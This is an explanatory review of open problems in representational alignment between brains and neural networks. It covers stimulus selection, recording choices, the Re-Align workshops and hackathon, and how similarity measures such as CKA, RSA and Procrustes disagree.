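# Open problems in "Getting aligned on representational alignment" and the work that has taken them up

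## What is representational alignment, and which problems did the paper leave open?

Representational alignment is the degree to which two information-processing systems represent the same things in similar ways. The systems can be people, animals or artificial neural networks. A representation here means a system's internal response to a stimulus, such as the pattern of activity in part of a person's brain when they look at a photograph, or the numbers in one layer of a neural network given the same photograph.

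Suppose two cooks each arrange twenty spice jars on a table so that similar spices stand close together. Both put cumin beside coriander and far from vanilla. The layouts agree even if one table is twice the size of the other and the cooks share no language. They would agree much less if one cook had arranged the jars by taste and the other by color, although both cooks know the same spices.

Representational alignment is separate from value alignment, which is the better-known sense of "alignment" in AI and means building a system whose goals and conduct fit human values. A network could group objects just as people do and still serve ends that people reject. Whether similar representations can help to secure similar values is an open question.

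### The paper and its purpose

*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025), a survey in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, is the standard statement of the field's unsolved problems. Its 33 authors work in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, at universities and at companies that include Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2023) released an earlier working paper with the same title and 30 authors.

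"Getting aligned on representational alignment" argues that the three fields keep repeating each other's work. The same idea goes by "latent space alignment", "conceptual alignment", "systems alignment", "representational similarity" and several other names, so a researcher in one field is unlikely to find the relevant papers in another. In one example from the working paper, a machine-learning method for linking a model's image representations to text representations amounts to linear regression, which neuroscientists often use to link one representational space to another. As a remedy, the paper proposes a common vocabulary, followed by a list of problems that all three fields share.

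### Five parts, with monkeys and people as the example

The paper's vocabulary divides a study of representational alignment into five parts. One of the paper's examples is an experiment by Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), reported in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*. The team wanted to know whether the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where perception connects with knowledge about objects, holds the same information in humans and monkeys.

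1. The stimulus set (the "data" in the paper) is whatever both systems receive. Here it was 92 images of isolated real-world objects, among them faces, body parts, animals and artificial things.
2. The two systems were the monkey brain and the human brain, with two monkeys and four people standing in for their species.
3. The measurements differed sharply. In the monkeys, electrodes picked up the firing of 674 single neurons, one cell at a time. In the people, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracked blood oxygen in 316 voxels, small blocks of tissue about two millimeters on a side that each contain a great many neurons.
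4. The embeddings are the form into which researchers convert raw measurements to make them comparable. This step is optional in general, but the 2008 study depended on it.
5. The similarity measure (the paper's "alignment function") turns the two embeddings into one score.

In symbols, the systems are functions $f$ and $g$ that map the stimuli $s_1,\dots,s_n$ to internal states. Researchers obtain measurements $X$ and $Y$ of those states, convert them into embeddings $V$ and $W$, and compute a single number $\delta(V,W)$. Sucholutsky and colleagues place few other requirements on $\delta$. It need not be symmetric, so the distance from monkey to human may differ from the distance from human to monkey.

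The embedding step solves what looks like a hopeless problem. No monkey neuron has a counterpart among the human voxels, and even two monkeys have different numbers of neurons, so nobody can line the recordings up unit by unit. Kriegeskorte and colleagues therefore made all their basic comparisons within one species. For every pair of images $i$ and $j$ they computed

$$d_{ij} = 1 - r(x_i, x_j),$$

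where $x_i$ is the list of responses of all the neurons (or all the voxels) to image $i$, and $r$ is the Pearson correlation. Two images that evoke the same pattern of activity get a 0; two that evoke unrelated patterns get a 1. The results fill a dissimilarity matrix, a table with 92 rows and 92 columns that holds 4,186 distinct pairs. Its rows and columns stand for images, with no trace of which neuron did what, and so the monkey table and the human table have the same shape. Correlating one table with the other is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, put forward as a way around exactly this matching problem. With the spice tables, it amounts to comparing the distances between jars and ignoring where on the table each jar stands.

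The two matrices matched closely. In both species, animate and inanimate objects formed separate clusters, with faces and bodies forming their own clusters among the animate objects. A shared split between animate and inanimate objects could have produced much of this match by itself, so the team also compared the finer similarities within categories and found that they matched too. About two-thirds of the individual images held a significantly consistent place in both species. The two least consistent images, an eggplant and the back of a human head, were also the only two that the human participants described as ambiguous. This is some evidence that the method captures how a brain interprets an object as well as how the object looks.

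Researchers can't always use electrodes or scanners, and much of the human data in this field comes from people's choices instead. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three items and picks the one that fits least. Picking the eggplant from an eggplant, a dog and a horse implies that the dog and the horse are the most similar pair. Choices over many triplets can be combined into a map of which things the person considers similar. To apply the same task to a neural network, the experimenter finds the two items whose representations are closest together and counts the third as the network's choice.

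### Three aims

Sucholutsky and colleagues sort the research by its goal. Measuring means finding out how similar two systems are, as in the monkey study. Bridging means bringing two sets of representations into a shared space to pool them or translate between them. A bridging version of the 2008 study would fit a mapping that predicts each human voxel's response from the monkey neurons. The distinction is not sharp, and the authors acknowledge in a footnote that RSA itself could count as bridging, because it moves both systems into a common space of distances.

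Increasing representational alignment means changing at least one system to make it more like the other. Researchers can't rewire a monkey's cortex to match a person's, so they nearly always change an artificial network. Neuroscientists train networks to predict brain activity, and engineers train a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher". The working paper also cites Muttenthaler and colleagues, who adjusted computer-vision models using human odd-one-out choices.

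### The five open problems

Section 5 of the paper lists the unsolved problems under five headings. The 2008 experiment provides a concrete example for each.

1. Selecting data and stimuli. The score can depend heavily on what the two systems see. A close match over 92 isolated objects leaves open what would happen with cluttered scenes, or with pictures chosen to pull apart features that usually occur together.
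2. Defining, probing and characterizing representations. Someone has to decide which brain region or network layer to look at and how to record from it, and fMRI can distort the information that the neurons carry. Under this heading the authors also place systems whose insides are out of reach, and the philosophical question of whether an internal response deserves the name "representation" at all. Their own answer is pragmatic: it does if it plays a representation-like role in behavior.
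3. Measuring alignment. Most similarity measures rest on an assumption that large differences in activity matter more than small ones. A brain or network may nevertheless rely just as much on a signal that barely moves its activity.
4. Whether representational alignment will help to align behavior. The authors hold that similar representations are neither necessary for similar outputs nor enough to guarantee them, but that the two are coupled tightly enough to make the attempt worthwhile. For the human half of the 2008 study there is some direct evidence of such coupling. Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, found that people tend to judge two objects similar when the objects evoke similar patterns in this region, and that the region predicted the judgments better than early visual cortex did.
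5. Possible risks. The closer an AI system comes to human representations, the harder it may be to tell its products from a person's. And "human" is not one target: whoever aligns a model to people has to choose which people, sometimes without noticing the choice, and the model may inherit their biases.

The list does not include how to increase alignment, even though this is the framework's third aim and the abstract includes the question of how to modify one system's representations to better match another's. The most likely reason is that the authors think researchers can already increase alignment, at least for artificial networks, and they cite many examples. The paper leaves open whether increasing alignment produces the wanted behavior (the fourth heading) and whether it is wise (the fifth).

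### What changed between 2023 and 2025

Both versions have the same five headings, and the 2023 version already discussed risks. Its passage on them is slightly longer, with an extra sentence calling for researchers to connect these risks to wider debates in their own fields. The later passage is narrower and is about the danger of optimizing AI systems for representational alignment.

Sucholutsky and colleagues have since added an earlier step to their discussion of extracting representations. In 2023 it began with the choice of layer or brain region, and it now begins with how the stimuli are presented to the two systems. Human vision refines its first impression over time, so a network without feedback connections may resemble a person who only glimpses a picture but differ from one who can look at it for longer. The order of presentation can also matter. The monkey study was far from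 ideal in these respects, because the monkeys saw each picture for 105 milliseconds with no gap before the next, while the people saw it for 300 milliseconds and then rested for 3.7 seconds. The matrices matched anyway, which arguably makes the result more impressive, but some of the remaining mismatch may come from the procedure rather than from differences between the species.

Both versions advise researchers to use several similarity measures, but only the later one gives the reason that "different metrics can yield different conclusions" about the same two systems. It also cites newer methods that compare how activity unfolds over time, whereas the working paper only noted that a single fixed response per stimulus leaves out such dynamics. The three aims were called "challenges" in 2023 and "objectives" in 2025, a small but helpful change because it separates what the field is trying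 to do from what stands in its way.

### The Re-Align workshops

Between the paper's two versions, part of the discussion took place at Re-Align, a yearly workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. All five organizers of the first edition, at ICLR 2024 in Vienna, are co-authors of the paper, and they announced that they wanted to expand it with insights from the meeting. The published version cites work presented there. Three of the six organizers of the second edition, at ICLR 2025 in Singapore, are also co-authors, and they encouraged contributors to use the paper's terminology and invited critiques of it.

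The 2024 organizers' first question was how to measure alignment. They also asked what its consequences are, how to increase or decrease it, and how it relates to value alignment. In 2025 the central theme was when and why systems come to have aligned representations and how scientists and engineers can intervene, which included the problem missing from the paper's section 5. Measurement still took up much of the program. The organizers wrote that there was little consensus on which measure best identifies similarity, and they set up a hackathon to work on the disagreement.

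For the third edition, at ICLR (2026), the organizers announced a shift in focus from how to measure alignment to what one can conclude from it and do with it. They named two areas, "neural control" and "downstream behavior". The first concerns when alignment lets a researcher intervene meaningfully on the behavior of a system, whether a language model or a brain. The second concerns whether one can steer when and how a model applies its knowledge. How to measure alignment was still unsettled. In the same call for papers, the organizers introduced a shared challenge with standard stimuli and implementations of the measures because, they wrote, research in the field "converges on central questions but diverges in its answers".

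Interest has grown quickly since then. ICLR's *Representational Alignment (Re$^4$-Align)* (2026) reports 303 main-conference submissions on these topics in 2024, 443 in 2025 and 688 in 2026, an average rise of 51% a year. ICLR also grew over those years, so the counts are better evidence of the amount of current work than of a rising share of machine learning.

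## How do the choice of stimuli and the way of recording change the answer?

Sucholutsky and colleagues warn that changing the stimulus set can dramatically change an alignment score. Ordinary photographs resemble what people see every day, but features that a scientist would like to separate occur together in them. An elephant, for example, has both a distinctive outline and wrinkled gray skin. If a person recognizes animals by their outlines and a network recognizes them by their skin, the two will still sort a thousand animal photographs in much the same way, and their dissimilarity matrices will match.

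The example is realistic because people rely more on overall shape, while most conventionally trained vision networks rely more on texture (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026, *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*). Sucholutsky and colleagues cite Dujmović and colleagues (2022), among others, for the general point that such confounds can make systems look more alike than they are. Brain studies have the same problem. Photographs of different kinds of object, or of near and distant scenes, also tend to differ in how much coarse and fine detail they contain, so it is hard to tell which difference a brain region responds to.

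Simple, carefully controlled stimuli have the opposite problem, because they can leave differences between models undetected. Early research on the retina used plain bars and gratings, but some retinal neurons respond to more complex events, such as an object moving against a moving background. Two models of the retina could therefore respond identically to gratings but differently to a film of a forest.

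Even a large natural dataset can be too narrow. Sucholutsky and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in which some neurons seemed to encode song titles when the researchers used one collection of text, but the same neurons seemed to encode dates of historical events when they used another. A researcher with only one collection would have had no reason to doubt what the neurons seemed to encode.

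The paper proposes mixing natural stimuli with controlled ones that break up important confounds, such as an elephant's outline filled with another texture. Researchers would then test on categories left out of the original analysis. They can also search for stimuli on which models disagree and show those to people or animals. Controlled experiments can then identify which feature caused the disagreement and help researchers choose the next stimuli.

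### Stimuli that make models disagree

If two models make incompatible predictions about an image, a person's response must be evidence against at least one of them. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) bases its method on this, synthesizing images that models classify differently. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) extended the method from classifications to representations in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*.

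They trained six copies of one convolutional network (a type that builds up its response from small patches of the image). Two learned to identify people, one from photographs and the other from synthetic faces. Two more, again one for each kind of image, were autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct images. The fifth learned to categorize everyday objects. The sixth learned "inverse rendering", which means recovering the settings, such as face shape and lighting, that a graphics program used to produce a synthetic face.

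To find faces that would tell these networks apart, the team treated each network in turn as if it were the human brain. A good stimulus set $\xi$ is one where the true model predicts its own data better than any rival does:

$$U(\xi)=\sum_m p(m)\,f\Big(\psi(m,m)-\max_{m'\neq m}\psi(m,m')\Big).$$

Here $p(m)$ is the prior probability that model $m$ is the best one, and $\psi(m,m')$ is the correlation between the dissimilarities that $m$ generates and those that $m'$ predicts. For $\psi(m,m)$ the prediction comes from a second copy of the network with a different random start, since a network would otherwise predict itself perfectly. The function $f(x)=-e^{-10x}$ gives a heavy penalty when another model predicts the dissimilarities better than the second copy does, and little extra credit when the second copy is better by a wide margin. A computer then adjusts the faces step by step to raise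 $U$.

Ninety people, thirty for each of three stimulus sets, arranged pairs of faces on a line from identical to maximally different, six pairs at a time. No network beat all the others on random pairs or on pairs spaced evenly from identical to very different. On the evenly spaced pairs, all six networks came close to the noise ceiling, the best score that the variation between people allows, so any one of them tested alone would have looked like a nearly perfect model of human judgments. The inverse-rendering network beat the other five on the controversial pairs and again on a second controversial set.

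That network had an advantage because it was trained with the same graphics program that drew the test faces. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 864 people and 72 stimulus sets. It added synthetic faces turned to different angles and photorealistic faces from an image generator.

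| Faces | Random pairs | Controversial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, seen from the front | No two networks differ significantly | The identification network and the autoencoder that learned from synthetic faces lose to the other four |
| Synthetic, at varied angles | Inverse rendering, synthetic-face identification and the photograph autoencoder lead | Inverse rendering and the photograph autoencoder beat the other four |
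| Photorealistic | Photograph identification beats the other five | Photograph identification and object categorization beat the other four |

Controversial pairs mostly magnified differences that were already there. On the turned faces, for example, the gap between inverse rendering and the synthetic-face autoencoder grew from 0.07 to 0.31 on a transformed correlation scale. The kind of face, however, changed which model did best. Inverse rendering led on faces from its own graphics program but not on photorealistic ones. Across all conditions, inverse rendering, photograph identification and object categorization tied for first, and all three fell well short of the noise ceiling. Controversial stimuli make an experiment more sensitive, but they don't make its result general, so the advice to vary the stimuli still applies. They also give a poor measure of how well a model matches people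 overall, since the search deliberately picks unusual cases. Golan and colleagues treat the score on them as a way to compare models, not as an absolute benchmark.

### A contest over models and images

The organizers of the Re-Align workshops held a competition on this problem at a 2025 hackathon. In *Representational Alignment (Re^3-Align Collaborative Hackathon)*, Cheung, Dong and colleagues (2025) asked Blue Teams to find varied models that agree and Red Teams to find differences among similar models that ought to agree. The background was the claim that capable models converge on one representation of the world, a claim Bosch and colleagues call premature.

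The Re-Align Workshop's *The Re-Align Hackathon* (2026) sets out stricter rules for the 2026 challenge. Blue Teams chose 20 vision models from a fixed list of about 140. Red Teams chose 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, or from ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds. The organizers scored both tracks with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' tables of similarities between images and equals 1 for a perfect match. The Blue score was the average CKA over all pairs of the chosen models, and the Red score was 1 minus the average CKA over the listed models. The Re-Align Workshop's *Announcing Accepted Re-align Challenge Reports* reports seven submissions, with 81 Blue and 90 Red attempts.

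The winning Red Team used only images of dogs and their wild relatives, and scored 0.5544. *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, from the Re-Align Workshop, explains why such a narrow set worked. It splits a model's responses into $X = M + W$, where $M$ holds the average response to each image's class and $W$ holds each image's deviation from that average. If the images include dogs, cars and furniture, the differences between class averages dominate the similarity table. Every model on the list is a competent classifier, so they all represent those differences similarly and CKA is high. If all the images belong to one class, every row of $M$ is the same, and CKA's centering step removes it, leaving only $W$, where the models differ.

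The algebra is exact for a single class, but the candidate images covered 118 dog breeds and 7 wild species, so some class structure must have survived. The winners also ran a long computer search for the most divisive 1,000 of 6,250 candidates and did not report how an equally thorough search over mixed categories would have scored. Another team scored within 0.005 of them. The explanation is convincing as mathematics, but the contest doesn't show how much of the score came from using dog images and how much from the search.

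The same entrants won the Blue track with 20 small, mostly convolutional models, scoring 0.7587 against 0.5557 for the organizers' baseline. The entrants had expected vision transformers, which relate all parts of an image to one another, to agree most. Their Re-Align Workshop paper, *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, suggests that limited capacity forces small networks into similar solutions. The evidence for this is thin, because their set of larger convolutional networks scored only slightly lower, at 0.7363, and they never submitted their transformer set for official scoring. A rival team did submit a transformer set, which scored 0.70. That team's Re-Align Workshop paper, *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*, attributes alignment to shared architecture instead. Deciding between these explanations would require networks that differ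 only in capacity.

The rival team also produced what may be the contest's clearest example of the stimulus problem. One of its sets of 20 models, a mixture of convolutional networks and transformers, had an average CKA of 0.96 over photographs from ten easily distinguished classes. Over tiny pictures from a hundred classes it fell to 0.75, and on the official images it was 0.68. The models were the same each time. (The team used only 500 images for each of its own two tests, and the image sets differed in resolution as well as in classes.)

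*Dogs aren't Cars*, the winners' paper about both entries, concludes that CKA over many categories reflects shared competence at the task more than shared representation. This slightly overstates the case, because telling dogs from cars is also part of a representation, and a network that couldn't do it would be badly misaligned with people. But a high score over mixed categories is weak evidence that two models agree on finer distinctions.

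*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (Saha, He and Khosla, 2026) presents a way to score how much models agree on a single image. The method rotates each model's representations to fit the average of all the models, recomputes the average, and repeats until it settles. Rotation leaves the distances within each model unchanged. The score for a new image is how closely the models' responses cluster in this shared space. Images that separate convolutional networks from one another also tend to separate transformers, and the same holds for small and large models. This pattern largely disappears in untrained vision networks, so it seems to come from learning.

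The low-scoring images tend to be cluttered, ambiguous or atypical, but the scores had no significant relationship with how memorable, nameable or recognizable people find an image. They also correlated little with the scores that Saha and colleagues computed from the brain scans of different people, so the images on which models disagree are not in general the ones on which human brains differ. This does not undermine controversial stimuli, which only require models to disagree with each other, but researchers who want to study differences between people will have to find their stimuli some other way.

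### Which layer, which region, which instrument

Researchers also have to decide which parts of each system to compare. Sucholutsky and colleagues write that comparing every part of one system with every part of the other would be ideal but is often infeasible, so researchers choose a few based on earlier work. In the face experiments by Guo and colleagues, the best choice depended on the stimuli. Middle layers best predicted people's judgments of frontal synthetic faces. They did worse on turned faces, for which the best layer was an early one in some networks and a late one in others. For photorealistic faces, late layers predicted best in the two most successful networks. No single layer corresponded to the space in which people judge similarity, and the team suggests that people may draw on several levels of processing at once.

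Recordings from single neurons show a similar pattern. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* reports that a combination of network layers, often two or three, approximates neurons in V4 (a middle stage of visual processing) better than a single layer does, and that the best layers often differ between natural and synthetic images. Popular benchmarks match each brain area to one layer, so a network scores lower if its matching representation is spread over several. Trying 16 layers and reporting the best one can also mislead, because one may fit well by luck. Guo and colleagues guarded against this by using other participants' judgments to choose the layer before scoring it on a new person.

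The recording method can also change the answer, because indirect methods such as fMRI and scalp EEG can weaken or exaggerate features relative to the information the brain can use. An fMRI voxel pools the activity of many neurons, so it responds strongly to faces if neurons that prefer faces lie close together. If neurons with opposite preferences are intermingled, their differences largely cancel out in the voxel, although other neurons may still be able to use them. Researchers can read every unit of an artificial network exactly, so some of the mismatch between a brain and a network may come from how the brain was recorded.

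### Responses that change with time and context

A brain's response to a picture depends on what the person is attending to and on the timing and order of presentation. Sucholutsky and colleagues advise researchers to present stimuli to both systems as similarly as possible and to randomize whatever they can't match. This only reduces the problem, because RSA still uses one response, or an average of several, as *the* representation of a stimulus.

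One response is to compare how activity changes, because two networks can pass through similar states while following different rules for getting from one state to the next. Dynamical Similarity Analysis, by Ostrow and colleagues, estimates each system's rule from its recorded activity and compares the rules. Sucholutsky and colleagues report that it identifies similarities among recurrent networks (networks that feed their activity back into themselves) more accurately than earlier methods, and that Guilhot and colleagues (2024) later confirmed its advantage over measures designed for static representations. Both results concern artificial networks, where researchers know a good deal about what the right answer should be. They don't have that check for brains, which are also noisier.

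Context can be built into the similarity measure too. Take a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. The dog seems to be the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. Put a picture of a deer beside them and people reject the canoe, because the dog and the cart both involve animals. No fixed table of similarities can give both answers. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context sensitivity improves human-machine visual alignment*, instead compute the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ in context $c$ as

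$$s_{ij|c}=\tilde{x}_i^{\top}A_c\,\tilde{x}_j,$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ and $\tilde{x}_j$ are the network's adjusted representations of the two images, and $A_c$ is a matrix that a small added network computes from the context image. The matrix stresses some features and plays down others. With the deer as context, it raises the similarity between pictures that contain animals.

The method predicted human choices up to 15% more accurately than a version without context, and it helped with all six networks tested, including three versions already adjusted to match human judgments. But the test favored the method because of how the triplets were made. Participants saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it, rather than picking an odd one out. Born and colleagues then built each triplet from the two chosen pictures and one rejected picture. The right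 answer therefore depended on the central picture by design, and a model that didn't use it was bound to struggle. The test doesn't measure how much context matters in an ordinary odd-one-out task, where only three pictures are in view.

### Sampling from people's minds

Collecting similarity judgments becomes impractical for large sets of stimuli, since a thousand images make 499,500 pairs. Sucholutsky and colleagues describe an alternative in which participants' responses generate the stimuli, so the experimenter doesn't have to pick them all in advance.

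Sanborn and Griffiths (2007) adapted Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that explore a huge space of possibilities by proposing small changes and accepting or rejecting them. In their method, a computer proposes each change and a person decides whether to accept it, for example by choosing which of two drawn animals looks more like a horse. After many rounds, the drawings come to resemble what the person thinks a horse looks like. If people's choices follow a certain probabilistic rule, which experimenters can check, each kind of drawing appears in proportion to its probability under the person's mental category.

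In serial reproduction, a participant hears a rhythm and taps it back, and the taps become the next rhythm to copy. Small errors accumulate toward what listeners expect, so the rhythms drift toward their mental templates. Harrison and colleagues (2020) gave participants a slider that changes one property of an object at a time, and researchers have used this method to find people's prototypes of faces, emotional tones of voice and musical chords.

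These methods produce typical examples rather than a response to every item in a fixed set, so researchers can't simply put the results in a dissimilarity matrix and compare it with a network's. A fair comparison would require drawing samples from the network as well. That may be feasible for image generators, because many of them produce pictures by diffusion, the gradual removal of noise, and Marjieh and colleagues (2023) have shown that serial reproduction is mathematically similar to diffusion.

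## Why do similarity measures disagree, and what does a high score show?

Two teams can show the same pictures to the same two systems, record the same units, and still reach opposite conclusions if they use different similarity measures. Each measure ignores some differences between representations and penalizes others, so Sucholutsky and colleagues don't recommend any single one. Besides RSA, which correlates two dissimilarity matrices, three measures are especially common.

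Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the responses of two systems, with one row for each stimulus and one column for each unit (a neuron, a voxel or an artificial neuron). Researchers first subtract each unit's average response, so that only differences between stimuli remain.

Linear regression measures how well weighted sums of the units in $Y$ can reproduce the units in $X$:

$$R^2 = 1-\min_B \frac{\|X-YB\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}.$$

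Here $B$ contains the weights, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Regression does not account for how strongly $Y$ expresses a signal, because a large weight can amplify a faint one. The result also depends on direction, since $Y$ may predict $X$ better than $X$ predicts $Y$. With enough units, regression can fit almost any set of responses, so researchers usually test the weights on new stimuli. Many also penalize large weights, which turns the method into ridge regression.

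Linear CKA compares the two systems' tables of similarities between stimuli and fits no weights:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

If each stimulus is a point in space, rotating the whole cloud of points or changing its overall size doesn't affect the CKA score, but stretching the cloud in one direction does.

Procrustes distance rotates or reflects $Y$ to fit $X$ as closely as possible and reports the angle that remains:

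$$\theta=\min_Q \arccos\frac{\langle X, YQ\rangle}{\|X\|_F\|Y\|_F},$$

where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection and $\langle X,YQ\rangle$ adds up the products of matching entries. Like CKA, it ignores rotation and overall size, but it gives more weight to faint signals. Researchers often rescale the angle to a score, $1-2\theta/\pi$, which equals 1 for a perfect match.

### Two systems with the same information

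Sucholutsky and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two imaginary systems. One uses 99% of its neurons for signal A and 1% for signal B, and the other does the reverse. Their paper describes the outcome only in words, but a small example is easy to calculate.

Three hypothetical systems, each with 100 units, process pictures of an elephant, a mouse, a truck and a teacup. Signal A is +1 for animals and −1 for objects, and signal B is +1 for large things and −1 for small ones. The A-heavy system has 99 units that carry A and one that carries B. The B-heavy system has 99 units that carry B and one that carries A. In the A-only system, all 100 units carry A, so it can't distinguish the elephant from the mouse.

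| Measure | A-heavy and B-heavy | A-heavy and A-only |
|---|---|---|
| Regression ($R^2$) | 1 | 0.99 (A-only predicts A-heavy) |
| Linear CKA | 0.02 | above 0.999 |
| RSA (squared Euclidean distances, Pearson correlation) | −0.48 | above 0.999 |
| Procrustes score | 0.13 | 0.94 |

Regression scores the A-heavy and B-heavy systems as identical because each contains everything needed to reconstruct the other. CKA and RSA score them as very different because the two systems arrange the pictures differently. In the A-heavy system, the squared distance from the elephant is 4 to the mouse and 396 to the truck. In the B-heavy system, these values are swapped. Both results are correct, because regression compares which information the systems hold, while CKA and RSA compare how much of each system's activity each piece of information takes up.

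The right-hand column is more worrying, because CKA and RSA give the A-only system nearly perfect scores even though it has lost all information about size. Regression does little better, since 99 of the 100 units are still perfectly predictable and the average hides the one that isn't. In the other direction, the A-heavy system predicts the A-only system perfectly. The example also makes regression look better than it should, because the units have no noise. In a brain, a single noisy neuron would carry B much less reliably than 99 of them, so the fit between the A-heavy and B-heavy systems would fall below 1.

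### One name, several scores

Even CKA alone can be calculated in several ways, because researchers have to estimate the quantities in its formula from a limited number of stimuli. Sucholutsky and colleagues list three estimators, which give scores of 0.02, −0.32 and −0.48 for the A-heavy and B-heavy systems. The usual estimator, which gives 0.02, counts each picture's similarity to itself. Every picture resembles itself in both systems, so this tends to raise the score. The effect is extreme here because those entries make up a quarter of a four-by-four table. It shrinks as the number of stimuli grows, but it can still matter in real experiments. Sucholutsky and colleagues report that Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested the usual estimator against an unbiased one on fMRI and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings and found the unbiased one better at detecting alignment driven by the stimuli.

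Recording too few neurons causes an error in the opposite direction. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) compares two separate groups of electrodes in the same brain region of the same animal, where the true CKA should average 1. The usual estimator and one that corrects only for the number of stimuli both gave values far too low, and these values depended heavily on how many neurons the electrodes recorded. A new estimator that also corrects for the number of neurons gave values close to 1. Between animals, CKA was about 0.6 in V1 (the first cortical stage of visual processing), 0.45 in V4 and 0.3 in the inferior temporal cortex. A network that scores 0.3 against an animal's inferior temporal cortex may therefore be about as similar to that animal as another animal is, but the same score against V1 would be poor.

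### Random numbers that score like a brain

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) tested what a high similarity score guarantees. They took recordings from five experiments on monkeys. For each experiment, they filled a table of the same size as the recordings with random numbers, then adjusted the numbers step by step to raise the table's similarity to the recordings. Along the way, they checked whether a linear classifier could read task information from the artificial data, such as the direction of the monkey's reach or the category of the object it saw.

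A score counted as "good" once the classifier could extract 90% of the task information available in the real recordings. This threshold varied with both the recordings and the similarity measure. In two of the experiments, monkeys watched colored moving dots and had to attend to either the color or the motion. A Procrustes score above 0.5 may be good for the recordings from the prefrontal cortex, but the recordings from the frontal eye field required more than 0.8, although the tasks were similar. For the prefrontal recordings alone, the threshold ranged from under 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures.

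Some artificial data never met this standard. For the frontal eye field, CKA and unregularized regression scores came close to 1, but the classifier still recovered less about which feature the monkey was attending to from the artificial data than from the real recordings. Ridge regression tested on new conditions did not reliably solve the problem either.

The explanation lies in the principal components of the recordings, which are the directions in which activity varies most, ranked by how much of the variance each one holds. When the computer maximized CKA, the artificial data matched the largest component early and the smaller ones only when the score was already very high. Cloos and colleagues derived why. Suppose that component $i$ has variance $\lambda_i$, and that noise of equal variance replaces component $k$. The two scores become approximately

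$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{\sum_{i\ne k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \cos\theta\approx\frac{\sum_{i\ne k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i},$$

where $\theta$ is the Procrustes angle. CKA squares the variances, and the cosine of the Procrustes angle does not. In the A-heavy system, where A has 99 times the variance of B, replacing B with noise lowers CKA by about 0.0001 and the cosine by 0.01. Converting the cosine to an angle then magnifies small losses near a perfect match, which makes the Procrustes score more sensitive still. The squaring also helps to explain why differences between class averages could dominate the CKA scores in the Re-Align challenge.

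Cloos and colleagues also searched for which combinations of scores are possible. With the frontal eye field recordings, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but a high CKA score guaranteed little about the Procrustes score. Procrustes is therefore the more demanding measure to report if a researcher can report only one.

These experiments show what is possible rather than what is typical, since ordinary networks are trained to do a task, not to maximize their CKA with a monkey's brain. A network that can do the task must also hold the task information somewhere. The warning applies most directly to researchers who train networks to match brain recordings, and the survey by Sucholutsky and colleagues lists one such study that used CKA as the target. But when Cloos and colleagues compared ordinary recurrent networks, trained on the dots task, with the two sets of recordings,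 the networks' ranking depended on the measure, and so did whether most of them beat simple baselines.

### Testing the measures themselves

A benchmark for similarity measures needs pairs of models whose true similarity is known, but nobody has a general definition of true similarity. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests 24 measures against six standards, using 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other).

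Two of the tests use models that differ only in their random starting point, and check whether a measure tracks differences in accuracy or in individual outputs. Three others use groups of models that ought to differ because of their training. Some groups learned from partly scrambled labels, some could rely on artificial shortcuts in the data, and some saw altered versions of the training examples. A good measure should score two models from the same group as more similar than two from different groups. The last test checks whether a measure scores neighboring layers of a network as more similar than distant ones.

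No measure did well everywhere. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. The little-used Jaccard similarity was the best for vision. It compares the lists of nearest neighbors that two models give each item. RSA did not stand out in general.

Small choices in preparing the data also had large effects. Two versions of Procrustes in the benchmark differ only in whether they first scale each representation to the same overall size. In one example with BERT, the task was to separate models by how scrambled their training labels were, and Procrustes scored 0.86 out of a perfect 1 without scaling but 0.49 with it. In one example with graphs, its correlation with differences in output was 0.63 with scaling but −0.18 without it. Overall size seems to carry useful information in some networks and add noise in others.

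Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, used a single standard, which was whether a measure can tell families of vision models apart. Their 35 models came from six families, such as convolutional networks trained with labels and transformers trained without them. They scored each measure by

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}})}},$$

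the gap between average similarity within families and average similarity between them, relative to the spread of the scores. RSA reached 3.95. Soft matching, which pairs up individual units, reached 3.59, Procrustes 3.03 and linear regression 2.02. Among the three methods that fit one model to another, the ones that allowed less freedom in the fit separated the families better.

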